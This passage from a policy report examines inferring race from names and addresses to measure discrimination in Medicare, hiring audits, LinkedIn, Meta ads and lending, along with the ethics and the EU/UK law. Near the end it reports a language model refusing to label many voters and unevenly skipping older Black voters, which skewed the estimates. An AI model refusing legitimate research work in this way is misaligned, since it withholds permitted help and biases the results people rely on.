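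CMS itself makes one prediction about individuals in the MBISG file, which sorts members into four categories by how likely they are to prefer survey material in Spanish, based partly on their estimated chance of being Hispanic. Researchers developed the prediction from a randomised experiment and have used it to decide who gets bilingual mailings. This departs from a strict reading of the rule, but it is easier to defend than the call list because the model predicts the language preference the sender needs to know, and someone who gets a bilingual survey by mistake can still answer in English.

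### Estimating race or asking for it

The quality-measurement bodies in this debate all prefer self-report but disagree about what to do until there is enough of it. The Institute of Medicine recommended in 2009 that organisations estimate race when they lack the data. One member of the CMS panel thought the worst option was to drop people with missing data, and the second worst was to use an inaccurate method, such as neighbourhood alone. Several members thought confidential reports based on MBISG would help hospitals, many of which have unreliable race data of their own.

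Panel members were more divided about publishing the results. Some worried about drawing conclusions from people's names, or about assigning a race to patients who had chosen not to give one. Elliott had addressed the second objection in a presentation before the discussion, saying that MBISG mostly serves people whom the old forms never let answer properly. That is a good answer for Medicare, but a weaker one for the insurance marketplaces, where applicants are given the question and can skip it.

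Another member feared that estimates would weaken the incentive to collect self-reports. The team running the meeting answered that organisations such as Kaiser, an early user of indirect methods, now have some of the highest rates of self-reported data. But organisations that cared enough to estimate race early may also have worked harder to collect it, so their high rates do not show that estimating helps collection.

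The inspector general wanted CMS to build its own source of self-reported race and then reconsider whether it needed estimates at all. CMS accepted three related recommendations, including using the answers it already had from nursing homes, but did not say whether it accepted this one. The inspector general also noted that MBISG still depends on Social Security's codes. People born in 1989 will not turn 65 until 2054, so the end of routine collection will affect younger members with disabilities first. As more members enroll without a code, MBISG will lose one of its main advantages over ordinary BISG.

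NCQA's rules give health plans little reason to collect more race and ethnicity data directly from members. The rules set no minimum share, though NCQA may introduce one. Its auditors check whether a plan has correctly labelled its data as estimated, but not whether the estimates are accurate. NCQA also lets plans count Medicare's enrolment data as coming directly from members, though it acknowledges that CMS uses an algorithm to fill in some of it. A plan can therefore appear to have collected Hispanic ethnicity from members when much of it came from a surname list.

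### Federal programmes in 2026

CMS published its Medicare Advantage comparisons by race every year from 2015, but the latest listed in its *Stratified Reporting* is from May 2024. CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule*, issued on 2 April 2026, also ended several requirements concerning disparities, not all of which involved race.

| Programme | What it compared or required | Status in 2026 |
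|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage quality reports | Care by race, using MBISG for clinical measures | Latest listed report is from May 2024 |
| MBISG research file | Race probabilities for Medicare members | Available to approved researchers and some government agencies |
| Health equity reward in plans' star ratings | Care for members with certain social risk factors | Dropped before it took effect |
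| Equity analyses of prior authorisation, the approval a plan requires before it covers some care | Decisions by income, eligibility for Medicaid and similar factors | Repealed |
| Plans' quality improvement programmes | Activities to reduce health disparities | Requirement repealed |

CMS had already stopped enforcing the requirement for the prior-authorisation analyses in June 2025, according to Ciannah Correa's *CMS Suspends New Medicare Advantage Prior Authorization Transparency Rules*. It is less clear whether the CMS Office of Minority Health, which was responsible for the race comparisons, is still open. KFF's *Which Federal Agencies Make Medicare Work* cites media reports that the government closed it in 2025, but CMS's *Leadership* page for the office still names a director.

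NCQA, a private organization, runs the broadest remaining reporting system. Its *Data, Measurement and Equity* lists 24 measures that plans can break down by race and ethnicity for 2027, up from five in 2022. NCQA publishes the results only as aggregates, so patients cannot use them to compare plans.

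## Proxies in hiring, advertising and online platforms

US employers often ask applicants and staff to report their race voluntarily, so an employer checking its own hiring may not need a proxy. Hiring software companies, websites that show job listings and ads, and outside auditors usually lack this data.

Employers' records of race are not always self-reported. The federal EEO-1 report, which counts a company's workers by race, has allowed employers to identify an employee's race by observation, according to Gibson Dunn's *NYC's Artificial Intelligence Law*. New York City has a stricter standard for testing hiring software.

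### New York City's ban on inferred race

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools to assess candidates for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate to get its impact ratio. Employers must publish the results, but the law does not require them to act on a low ratio.

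Auditors may not use inferred race, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). If applicants did not state their race, auditors must put them in an "unknown" category, and the employer must publish how many applicants are in it.

This can hide a disparity if the people who decline to answer differ from those who answer. In the invented example below, half of each group declines.

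| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 0.75 |
| Those who answered | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Those who declined | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 0.50 |

The auditor can calculate only the middle row, which shows no disparity. If declining were unrelated to selection within each race, the ratio would still be about right, though less precise.

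The auditor could see a warning sign without inferring anyone's race, because the tool selected 15% of the applicants in the unknown category and 20% of the rest. But the law requires employers to publish only the number of applicants in that category, not their selection rate.

An employer with too little race data can use an audit based on other employers' data if it is using the tool for the first time or has contributed its own data. Those employers may have used the tool to fill very different jobs. Alternatively, the auditor can use test data, and the city requires only an explanation of where that data came from. In either case, the employer can comply without learning how the tool treats its own applicants.

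The law does not cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply. It therefore excludes some of the most influential hiring algorithms, including those that determine who hears about a job.

### How LinkedIn measures disparities

About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race in the company's voluntary survey. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes how LinkedIn combines these answers with BISG. The company had considered inferring race from members' affiliations, but did not want to assign anyone a race. It also considered adjusting the survey results for differences between members who answer and those who don't, but judged this too unreliable.

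Two teams take part in each measurement. A testing team handles the race data, and a product team has the outcomes, such as whether an algorithm made an error about each member. The process works as follows:

1. The testing team randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers. This is a form of differential privacy, which adds noise so that nobody can be sure what a particular person answered.
2. The team adds BISG probabilities based on surname and ZIP code area. It lowers any probability above 82.5% to just under that level and divides the difference among the other groups. It does the same to the survey answers, so that they look like BISG estimates.
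3. The team encrypts the member IDs and race probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes the originals.
4. The product team encrypts the IDs a second time, shuffles the records and returns them. It also sends its own records, with IDs and outcomes encrypted.
5. The testing team adds its own encryption to the product team's IDs. The two layers give the same result in either order, so each member's IDs now match. The testing team joins the records and deletes the IDs.
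6. The testing team decrypts the race probabilities and uses them to calculate an average outcome for each group. The outcomes stay encrypted throughout, because LinkedIn uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers.
7. The product team decrypts the group averages.

| Information | Testing team | Product team |
|---|---|---|
| Race probabilities with member IDs | Briefly, before encryption | Encrypted only |
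| Outcomes with member IDs | Encrypted only | Yes |
| Race probabilities without IDs | Yes | Encrypted only |
| Group averages | Encrypted only | Yes |

Neither team can therefore see a member's identity, race probabilities and outcome together. LinkedIn also requires each new measurement to be approved and to include a minimum number of records. It forbids repeated tests on nearly identical groups, because subtracting one result from another could expose an individual. Members can opt out.

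These protections reduce accuracy, especially for small groups. Suppose 100,000 members answer the survey and 500 are Native American. Each answer has about a 1.05% chance of being changed to any particular wrong category. About 474 of the Native American members' answers stay the same, but about 1,047 answers from other groups are changed to Native American, so more than two-thirds of the answers in that category come from people who are not Native American. The overall effect is smaller because most members' probabilities come from BISG.

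The 82.5% cap also tends to shrink measured disparities. Suppose half the members are Black and half are white, and everyone's race is known. If each person counts as 82.5% their own race and 17.5% the other, the measured gap is 65% of the true one. LinkedIn's system spreads the remainder over five groups, so the reduction will differ. This reduction adds to the weighted estimator's usual errors. Badrinarayanan and colleagues leave correction for the randomly changed answers to future work.

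In a trial without the homomorphic encryption, the method estimated that 23.3% of white members and 21.9% of Black members held senior roles. An earlier LinkedIn analysis that used only survey answers found 34.6% and 33.4%. The share was higher for white members in both analyses, by 1.4 and 1.2 percentage points, but the samples differ too much for this comparison to be a good test of the method's accuracy. The higher figures in the survey suggest that its respondents are more senior than other members.

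### Meta's system for ad audiences

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, but Meta's algorithms determine which of its members see the ad. In June 2022 the federal government sued Meta, alleging that its housing ad system violated the Fair Housing Act by discriminating based on race and other characteristics. A court approved a settlement six days later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum under the act, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

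Meta launched the system for US housing ads in January 2023 and extended it to job and credit ads that October (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*). The system takes gender from users' profiles. It estimates race from surname and ZIP code using BISG, and adds noise to the totals to protect privacy.

The system compares two sets of shares. One is each group's share of the times Meta showed this ad. The other is the group's share of all the ads that Meta showed to the eligible audience in the previous 30 days. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the variance:

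variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of eligible audience's ads − group's share of this ad's showings|

Suppose an ad's showings are 25% Black, 20% Hispanic, 47% white and 8% other, while the eligible audience is 15% Black, 20% Hispanic, 55% white and 10% other. The variance is ½ × (10 + 0 + 8 + 2) = 10%, so a tenth of the showings would have to go to different groups to match the eligible audience.

When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users, which changes the ad's chance of winning the automated auction to be shown to them. The model that adjusts the bids uses the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user learned from Meta's other data, but it does not receive anyone's estimated race. BISG therefore measures the audience as a whole, but the measurement still affects which individuals see an ad.

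The settlement set targets for housing ads shown at least 1,000 times. Variance by estimated race had to be no more than 10% for 81% of these ads, and variance by gender had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of them.

Errors in BISG can make an ad appear to meet the limit when it does not. Suppose the eligible audience is half Black and half white, but 66% of an ad's showings go to Black users, a variance of 16%. If BISG mislabels a fifth of each group at random, the measured Black share is 59.6% and the measured variance is 9.6%. Errors related to who sees the ad could instead make the measured variance too high.

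### What an outside test of Meta's system found

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical ads and declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad to turn on Meta's system for reducing discrimination in ad delivery. They used ads for hair products, golf, education, insurance and finance instead of housing because Meta can reject a housing ad that the advertiser doesn't declare. They built the audiences using North Carolina voters' self-reported race and arranged them so that they could infer a viewer's race from the viewer's location.

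Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. However, the researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads run with the system on. This may make those ads' audiences look closer to the eligible audience than they were.

A comparison using the hair-product ad does not depend on that estimate:

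| How the researchers declared the ad | Share of showings to Black users |
|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| No special category | 60–65% |

The system had much less effect on job and credit ads, where Meta adopted it voluntarily and had no binding targets. This result comes from one ad shown to three audiences, so the difference may not be the same for real job ads.

Across all the pairs, ads with Meta's system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw fewer ads. An alternative that splits the ad's budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost than Meta's system.

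The settlement also counts showings instead of people. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. And because an ad shown 1,000 times counts as much as one shown a million times, Meta could meet its targets while leaving the largest ads uncorrected, though Imana and colleagues do not show that it did. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings.

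The outside reviewer, Guidehouse, confirmed in its first two reports that Meta had met the targets. But Meta paid Guidehouse and supplied the totals, which Guidehouse could not check against individual records. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system covers only race and gender, so it does not address discrimination by disability or against particular combinations of race and gender.

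Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. A month later, Meta's *Introducing Graph API v26 and Marketing API v26* (2026) still listed special rules for housing, job and financial ads. Those rules limit how advertisers choose an audience, so they do not show whether Meta still corrects which members of that audience see the ads.

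### Auditing ads with inferred race

Outside auditors usually test an ad platform with paired ads. They target two ads at the same audience at the same time, one that they expect the algorithm to skew towards a group and one that they don't. Competition from other advertisers and differences in who is online affect both ads, so a difference in who sees them suggests that the algorithm is the cause.

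These audits have relied on the few states whose voter files record race. BISG would allow audits elsewhere, but platforms report only totals, so auditors cannot weight each viewer by race probability. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied the effects of instead building the audience from BISG labels.

They applied BISG with a 50% cutoff to 100,000 North Carolina voters. Of the people it labelled Black, 50% were Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those it labelled white, 14% were Black. BIFSG was much more precise in Xin and colleagues' North Carolina study, where 74% of the people it labelled Black were Black.

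Suppose an algorithm shows a neutral ad to 6.5% of everyone, and a job ad to 5.2% of Black users and 7.8% of everyone else. If the auditor knows everyone's race and targets equal numbers of Black and white people, Black users are 50% of the neutral ad's audience and 40% of the job ad's, a skew of 10 points. With BISG labels and the error rates above, the result is different:

| | Sees the neutral ad | Sees the job ad |
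|---|---|---|
| People labelled Black | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| People labelled white | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| Share of the audience labelled Black | 50% | 46.7% |

The measured skew is only 3.3 points. With a target audience of 10,000, it would not be statistically significant, so the auditor would miss it. The same test would easily detect the skew if the auditor knew everyone's true race.

Imana and colleagues proved that labelling errors reduce the measured skew if the algorithm responds to people's actual race and the errors are otherwise unrelated to who sees the ad. If the algorithm responds to neighbourhood, these conditions could fail and the audit could overstate the skew, much as BIFSG labels overstated the gap in North Carolina car-insurance premiums.

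Their correction uses the known error rates to work backwards. If b is the share of Black users who see the job ad and w is the share of everyone else, then

0.497b + 0.503w = 6.51%

0.144b + 0.856w = 7.43%

The solution is b = 5.2% and w = 7.8%, the true rates. The method then estimates how many Black and white people saw each ad and tests whether the difference is significant.

The researchers tested this only in simulations, where it detected skews that uncorrected audits missed. With an audience of 10,000, the uncorrected audit missed skews in which Black users saw the job ad at roughly 74–92% of the neutral rate. Larger audiences and higher BISG cutoffs both narrowed this range, but a higher cutoff left fewer people to target.

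The correction also magnifies differences that arise by chance, just as it turns the 0.9-point gap between the labelled groups in the example into a 2.6-point gap between the actual groups. An ordinary significance test on the corrected numbers could therefore indicate skew where there is none. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that their method accounts for the average error but not for how much the error varies. Auditors should also measure error rates on people like those they plan to target, which is hard in a state that does not record voters' race.

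### Estimated race at Uber and perceived race at Airbnb

Rieke and colleagues (2022) tested race inference on Uber users in *Imperfect Inferences*. According to Imana and colleagues' summary, the estimates sometimes overstated disparities and sometimes understated them, but were still useful for finding which group did worse. That may be enough for a company deciding which part of its service to investigate, but it is not enough to set a numerical target or judge whether a change has halved a gap. Inferred race can also reverse the direction of a gap, as it did in Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez's study of small-business loans. Badrinarayanan and colleagues also cite *Imperfect Inferences* for evidence that BISG works less well for younger people, possibly because its census tables are old.

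Airbnb uses Project Lighthouse to measure whether hosts accept guests of different races at different rates. The project relies on *perceived* race, which people judge from a guest's name and photograph. An outside partner makes these judgments so that Airbnb does not have to label its own guests.

The project protects guests' data with encryption, k-anonymity and p-sensitivity. Under k-anonymity, each record must share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. Under p-sensitivity, each group of matching records must contain at least p different values of the sensitive information. Without p-sensitivity, ten guests with matching details could all have the same perceived race, and anyone who knew that a guest was among the ten would learn that guest's perceived race.

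Perceived race is often the better measure when people discriminate based on a name or photograph, because they can act only on the race they perceive. Suppose hosts on a rental platform reject 20% of the guests they perceive as Black and 10% of everyone else. If they recognise only 60% of Black guests as Black and perceive nobody else as Black, they reject 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16% of self-reported Black guests. The gap in rejection rates is 10 percentage points by perceived race and 6 by self-reported race.

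Both figures are correct. A company trying to change hosts' behaviour needs the first, which measures how hosts respond to a guest who seems Black. To estimate the harm to Black guests, it needs the second, which measures how much worse they fare overall.

BISG is a poor substitute for a host's perception of a guest's race because it uses the guest's home address, which the host may not know. A recruiter reading a résumé may see the applicant's name but no photograph, so people asked to judge perceived race in a hiring audit should see only what the recruiter sees. Their judgements may still differ from the recruiter's. Perceived race matters much less for an ad algorithm that responds to browsing habits, and self-reported race is usually the better benchmark there.

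### Disparate impact in employment in late 2026

Federal employment law still prohibits practices with an unjustified disparate impact, a rule Congress wrote into the employment discrimination statute in 1991. But the April 2025 executive order that led to the change in credit rules also covers employment.

In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general accused the federal government of falsely describing these protections as illegal in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed. They are parties to a political dispute, but the law supports them on this point, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

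Workers can therefore still sue, and states can still enforce their own laws, even if federal agencies do not pursue such cases. In New York City, an employer's published bias audit could help a rejected applicant decide whether to bring a claim.

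## Arguments for and against inferring race from names

New York City forbids auditors of hiring software from inferring anyone's race, while Colorado's draft rule would have required life insurers to do so. Both governments wanted to expose discrimination, but they disagreed about whether an institution may estimate people's race without asking them. More accurate estimates would resolve only part of that disagreement.

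### Disparities that nobody measures

The main argument for inference is that institutions rarely correct a disparity they have not measured, and many cannot measure one without estimating race. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2019) compares how US companies obtain data on race in credit, employment and health care. It quotes a 2003 analysis of health disparities, which concluded that having such data does not guarantee action but that lacking them "essentially guarantees that none of those actions will occur".

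Mortgage lending offers some support for the argument that reporting data on disparities helps reduce them. New reporting rules took effect in 1990, and the 1992 figures showed a significant rise in loans to minority and lower-income communities. Community groups also used the published data to press lenders for change. But Bogen and colleagues caution that the figures may only have recorded a change already under way.

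Companies can also measure a gap and then do nothing about it. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on or near fairness testing, most of them at technology companies. Some said fairness work could be abandoned if it did not improve the figures their companies cared about. One described lawyers weighing the benefits of a test against the risk that its results would surface in a lawsuit. Andrus and colleagues worry that rushed data collection could create a "veneer" of reduced bias while leaving the causes of discrimination in place. They recommend that, before collecting data, a company set a goal and plan how its staff will be able to act on it.

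Investigators can find some discrimination without race data. One practitioner in the study worked with a client's staff to map how the client's system might disadvantage a group, without using any of the client's data. This approach can point to a cause, but it cannot show how large a gap is or whether a remedy has reduced it.

### Limits on asking

Defenders of inference also argue that institutions often cannot ask about race, and that the people who answer differ from those who don't. In 2021 President Biden ordered US federal agencies to look for racial disparities in their programmes, an order President Trump revoked in January 2025. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the plans of 25 agencies and found that 21 named missing demographic data as an obstacle.

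The Privacy Act of 1974 lets an agency collect only the personal information it needs for its work, and restricts sharing between agencies. Treasury officials feared that a compulsory question about race would make people less likely to comply with tax law. The housing department had race data only for successful applicants to one disaster-aid programme, so it could not tell whether approval rates differed by race.

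People often distrust voluntary questions about their demographics. When a social media company asked users whether they would share demographic details to help diversify its search results, they generally said no and wanted to know what the company would then stop showing them.

Critics can answer that these are reasons to change laws and forms, and that inference removes the pressure to do so. Eight of the 25 agencies had committed to changing their forms. US privacy law keeps the tax agency from routinely obtaining the race that people reported to the census, but lets it estimate their race from their names, which is less accurate and involves no more consent.

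However, new forms cannot help with past decisions. A regulator examining five-year-old car loans may be unable to reach many of the borrowers, and those who reply may not be typical of the whole group.

### Estimating a group without labelling its members

An auditor can estimate a disparity from probabilities without assigning anyone a race. Some of the people Andrus and colleagues interviewed thought that group-level inference might avoid the objections to classifying individuals. LinkedIn's encrypted system is based on this reasoning.

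A US appeals court has accepted evidence based on race inferred from names. The East Ramapo school district, north of New York City, elected its nine board members at large, so one majority could fill every seat. Most of the district's white families used private schools, and most public-school pupils were Black or Latino. A local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and several voters sued under the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits election systems that dilute minority votes.

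The plaintiffs had to show that Black and Latino voters preferred different candidates from white voters. Because ballots are secret, experts compare how each polling place voted with the racial makeup of its voters. They have usually based that makeup on census estimates of adult citizens, which include people who never vote. With BISG, they can use the names and addresses in the voter file to estimate the makeup of those who actually voted.

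The trial court ruled for the plaintiffs in May 2020 and, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, ordered the district to propose a plan with nine wards. The Second Circuit upheld the decision in *Clerveaux v. East Ramapo Central School District* (2021) and found that the trial judge had properly relied on BISG instead of the traditional data. It also cited other evidence, including the near-perfect correlation between race and type of school and the district's bad faith during the case.

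*A Novel Method for Showing Racially Polarized Voting* (Barreto et al., 2022) recommends BISG for such cases, especially where the size of a jurisdiction or the quality of its records makes other methods hard to use. The New York Civil Liberties Union, which helped represent the East Ramapo plaintiffs, funded the initial research. The ruling makes BISG easier to use in court, but it concerned one district's elections, and an appeals court reviews a trial judge's factual findings only for clear error. The ruling therefore does not establish that BISG is accurate for car loans or in another state.

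Group estimates can still harm the people they describe. In July 2015 New Zealand's Labour Party, then in opposition, analysed surnames in leaked records of Auckland house sales. It announced that people with Chinese surnames had bought almost 40% of the homes, although ethnic Chinese people were about 9% of the city's residents. Labour presented this as evidence of foreign buying, but a surname does not show where a buyer lives or what passport they hold. The party named no individual buyers, yet its announcement cast suspicion on Chinese New Zealanders.

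Group estimates can also turn into individual labels when someone has to act on them, as when the CFPB sent cheques to Ally's borrowers.

### The claim to define oneself

One objection to inferring race is that people have the authority to state their own, so a company that estimates it without their knowledge takes that decision away from them, even if the estimate is right. One social media employee told Andrus and colleagues that the company would not infer race without "fully informed user consent". Another interviewee, who worked in hiring, was "deeply opposed" to inferring race in that field.

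*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a paper on the use of names in language-processing research, describes a similar harm when software infers gender and so misgenders trans people. It counts this as disrespectful and as damaging to their autonomy and dignity.

One argument for inference is that an audit examines how an institution treats people, and an institution can treat people badly without asking how they identify. If investigators needed every borrower's consent before looking for a pattern, a discriminatory lender would be much harder to catch. This argument is persuasive in car lending, where the law stops lenders from asking about race. It is weaker when someone has seen a question about race and declined to answer, because inferring their race overrides that choice. Analysts could limit inference to people who were never asked, but the results would be biased if those who declined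 had different outcomes.

Letting people opt out, as LinkedIn does, works as a compromise only if they know about the estimate. Some privacy laws let people see the data a company holds about them, but a legal specialist told Andrus and colleagues it was unclear whether this includes inferred data. A company that infers race might therefore have to show customers its guesses, which may be one reason companies are reluctant to infer it.

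### Treating race as readable from a name

Race is a social category, and names do not have a race. A program that returns "Black" for the surname Washington presents a pattern created by slavery and later naming customs as a fact about one person. Bogen and colleagues report a similar criticism in health care, where some argue that sorting patients by race reinforces racial categories, whether patients report their race or analysts estimate it. Andrus and colleagues warn that once a proxy becomes routine, analysts may stop thinking about its inadequacies.

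Gupta and colleagues agree that race is socially constructed, but argue that because racial categories affect how people fare, a government needs to measure those effects. Names sometimes contribute to these effects. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than similar ones with typically Black names.

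That experiment justifies using names to study how employers react to names. It does less to justify using them to study blood pressure or tax audits, where the name itself usually has no effect and is only weak evidence of how someone identifies. The objection is strongest against hard labels, which assign each person a single race. A census table can accurately give the share of Jacksons who are Black, but a file that lists every Jackson as Black mislabels the rest.

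### Errors in small groups

An audit should protect the groups most exposed to unfair treatment, but proxies are least accurate for Native American and multiracial people. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, compared language models with older tools on 19,998 North Carolina voters. They had to leave out of the accuracy test the 2,000 voters who had reported being American Indian, multiracial or of another race, because none of the tools could return their category. An auditor using such tools could declare a lender fair without any figure for these groups.

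Asking people directly does not fully solve the problem. A health-care practitioner told Andrus and colleagues that very detailed categories can leave a patient as "an N of 1", with no group large enough to learn from. But self-reports can at least be combined across years or companies until there are enough of them, whereas combining inaccurate estimates does not make them more accurate.

### Choosing the method that gives the smallest gap

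A company that audits itself can try several proxies and publish the most flattering result. In the small-business loans that Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez studied, BIFSG overstated the Hispanic–white gap, while NamePrism understated it by about 30%.

Pipal and colleagues knew the true size of two gaps among North Carolina voters and used their tools to estimate them. The table converts the errors they report into the gaps an analyst would have published, to show how wide the choice can be.

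| Method | Democratic registration, Black minus white | Average age, white minus Black |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 52.9 points | 4.3 years |
| Surname alone, weighted estimator | 10.3 points | 0.5 years |
| Surname alone, most likely race | 19.5 points | 1.2 years |
| BISG with census tracts, weighted estimator | 22.2 points | 1.0 year |
| pyethnicity (a neural network), most likely race | 27.2 points | 3.8 years |
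| Claude Haiku 4.5 (a language model), labels | 33.8 points | 10.3 years |
| BIRDiE with county-based BISG | 54.1 points | 4.9 years |

An analyst who wanted a small registration gap could report 10 points instead of 53 and cite a standard method. A method's accuracy on the registration gap also doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on the age gap. Haiku's labels were second only to BIRDiE in how close they came to the true registration gap, but they were furthest from the true age gap.

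A regulator can prevent this by naming the method in advance, as Colorado's draft did. But Greenwald and colleagues warn that a lender that knows the method might adjust its decisions to suit it. A regulator can also require several estimates. Pipal and colleagues ran BIRDiE with three ways of handling differences between counties. With surname-only probabilities, the three estimates of the registration gap spanned 14.9 points, and the worst was off by 12.0. With tract-based probabilities, they spanned 4.3 points, and the worst was off by 2.3. An auditor can calculate the spread without knowing anyone's race, although close agreement does not prove that the estimates are right.

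These studies show that a company could manipulate an audit in this way, not that any company has done so.

### Using names to single people out

People have long used names to exclude others without the help of statistics. In 2021 a whistleblower revealed that Pontins, a British holiday-park company, had given its staff a list of common Irish surnames, headed "undesirable guests", to keep out Irish Travellers, a traditionally nomadic ethnic group. In 2024 Britain's equality regulator concluded that the company had broken the law. Because Irish people who are not Travellers also have these surnames, the list's poor precision spread the harm to them.

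Nazi Germany imposed additional names on Jews because their existing names did not reliably identify them. A decree of August 1938 required Jewish people whose first names were not on an official list of Jewish names to add "Israel" or "Sara", so that officials could recognise them as Jews from their documents.

General language models make this kind of sorting easier and extend it to groups for which few people had a name list or training data, such as the Lebanese sects and Indian castes in Dasanaike's tests. He obtained entire voter rolls for five other countries by scraping public election websites or using online archives. Someone planning to harass a minority could gather the same materials.

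Refusals by language models offer limited protection. In Pipal and colleagues' test, Haiku explicitly refused to classify 21% of the voters and answered "Unknown" for most of the others it left unlabelled. But Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 91% of voters, and a small open model running on the researchers' own computer labelled 96%. Dasanaike notes that local models reduce privacy concerns because names do not go to an outside company. But this also means no company can refuse a request or notice abuse.

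Refusals can also distort legitimate research. Haiku left 75% of Black voters unlabelled but only 18% of Hispanic voters, and it answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. It overstated the age gap by 6.0 years, of which this selection accounted for 4.4.

Neighbours and local officials can often recognise a Shia or Dalit name themselves, so language models add less danger in a village than they do when someone wants to sort millions of strangers. Even a model that is wrong a third of the time is dangerous, because it also endangers people it mistakes for members of a persecuted group.

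### European and British law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special category" data, including data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. An organisation needs an ordinary legal basis to process such data and must also meet one of several listed conditions, such as explicit consent.

In August 2022 the EU's highest court held that this protection also applies to data likely to reveal sensitive information indirectly. The case, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required public officials to declare details of their "spouse, cohabitee or partner", according to law.co.il's *EU Court Takes a Broad View of the Term "Special Categories"* (2022). Readers of a published declaration could infer an official's sexual orientation from a partner's name. The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU Expands Scope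 of "Special Category Data"*, includes racial and ethnic origin in its account of what the ruling covers.

A broad reading of the ruling could make almost any customer list sensitive, because many names suggest an ethnic origin. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, is narrower: a company processes ethnic data only if it uses customers' names because they indicate ethnicity, not if it merely holds them. Running BISG or a similar tool on named customers would therefore count as processing special category data under either approach. The ruling came after Brexit, as Panopticon's *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022) notes, so it does not bind British courts.

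Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has a specific exception for equality monitoring, which lets an organisation process data on ethnic origin without consent to check whether it treats groups equally. The organisation may not use the data to make decisions about a particular person, and it must stop using a person's data if they object in writing. These conditions match the distinction between estimating a disparity and labelling an individual. Andrus and colleagues note that the regulator has also published guidance on using special category data to test algorithms for fairness.

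The EU's AI Act has a narrower exception. It lets providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, and life and health insurance, process special category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

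The AI Act separately bans some systems that infer race from biometric data such as faces, but a written name is not biometric data. Inferring race from names to test for bias is therefore not automatically illegal in the EU, although a company would have to justify it much more fully than in the United States.

### Alternatives to inference

Some alternatives provide information about race, while others only protect it.

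| Approach | Source of information about race | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary question | Everyone who chooses to answer | Those who answer may differ from those who don't |
| Survey of a random sample | People selected by the researcher | High cost, some non-response and few people from small groups |
| Trusted third party | Answers or estimates held outside the institution | The institution may leave hard decisions to the third party |
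| Encrypted computation | Answers or estimates that staff cannot link to a person's outcomes | Technically demanding, and does not correct biased data |
| Inference | Names and addresses | Errors may be related to the outcome, and people have not consented |

Voluntary collection best respects people's own account of their race. Institutions can probably raise response rates by explaining how they will use the answers and later reporting what they found. One health-care practitioner described this to Andrus and colleagues as "data donation", like giving blood. Voluntary collection suits a hospital, which may also need the information for treatment, better than a company that people already distrust.

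A third party can hold race data that people would not give to the company. An adviser to technology companies suggested that outside auditors could insist on enforceable public promises to use the data only for fairness testing. But the third party would also have to decide which groups to compare and what to do about a gap. Andrus and colleagues warn that these questions could go unanswered if the company no longer feels responsible for them.

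Encryption reduces the need to trust either party. In a related approach, people's answers stay on their own devices, which send out only totals with added noise. Partnership on AI's *A Sociotechnical Examination of Differentially Private Federated Statistics* recommends that experts on social inequality help choose the groups and the way of collecting data, because cryptography cannot settle those questions. Cryptography also cannot correct the data, so if BISG mislabels Black residents of wealthy areas, an encrypted calculation will contain the same errors.

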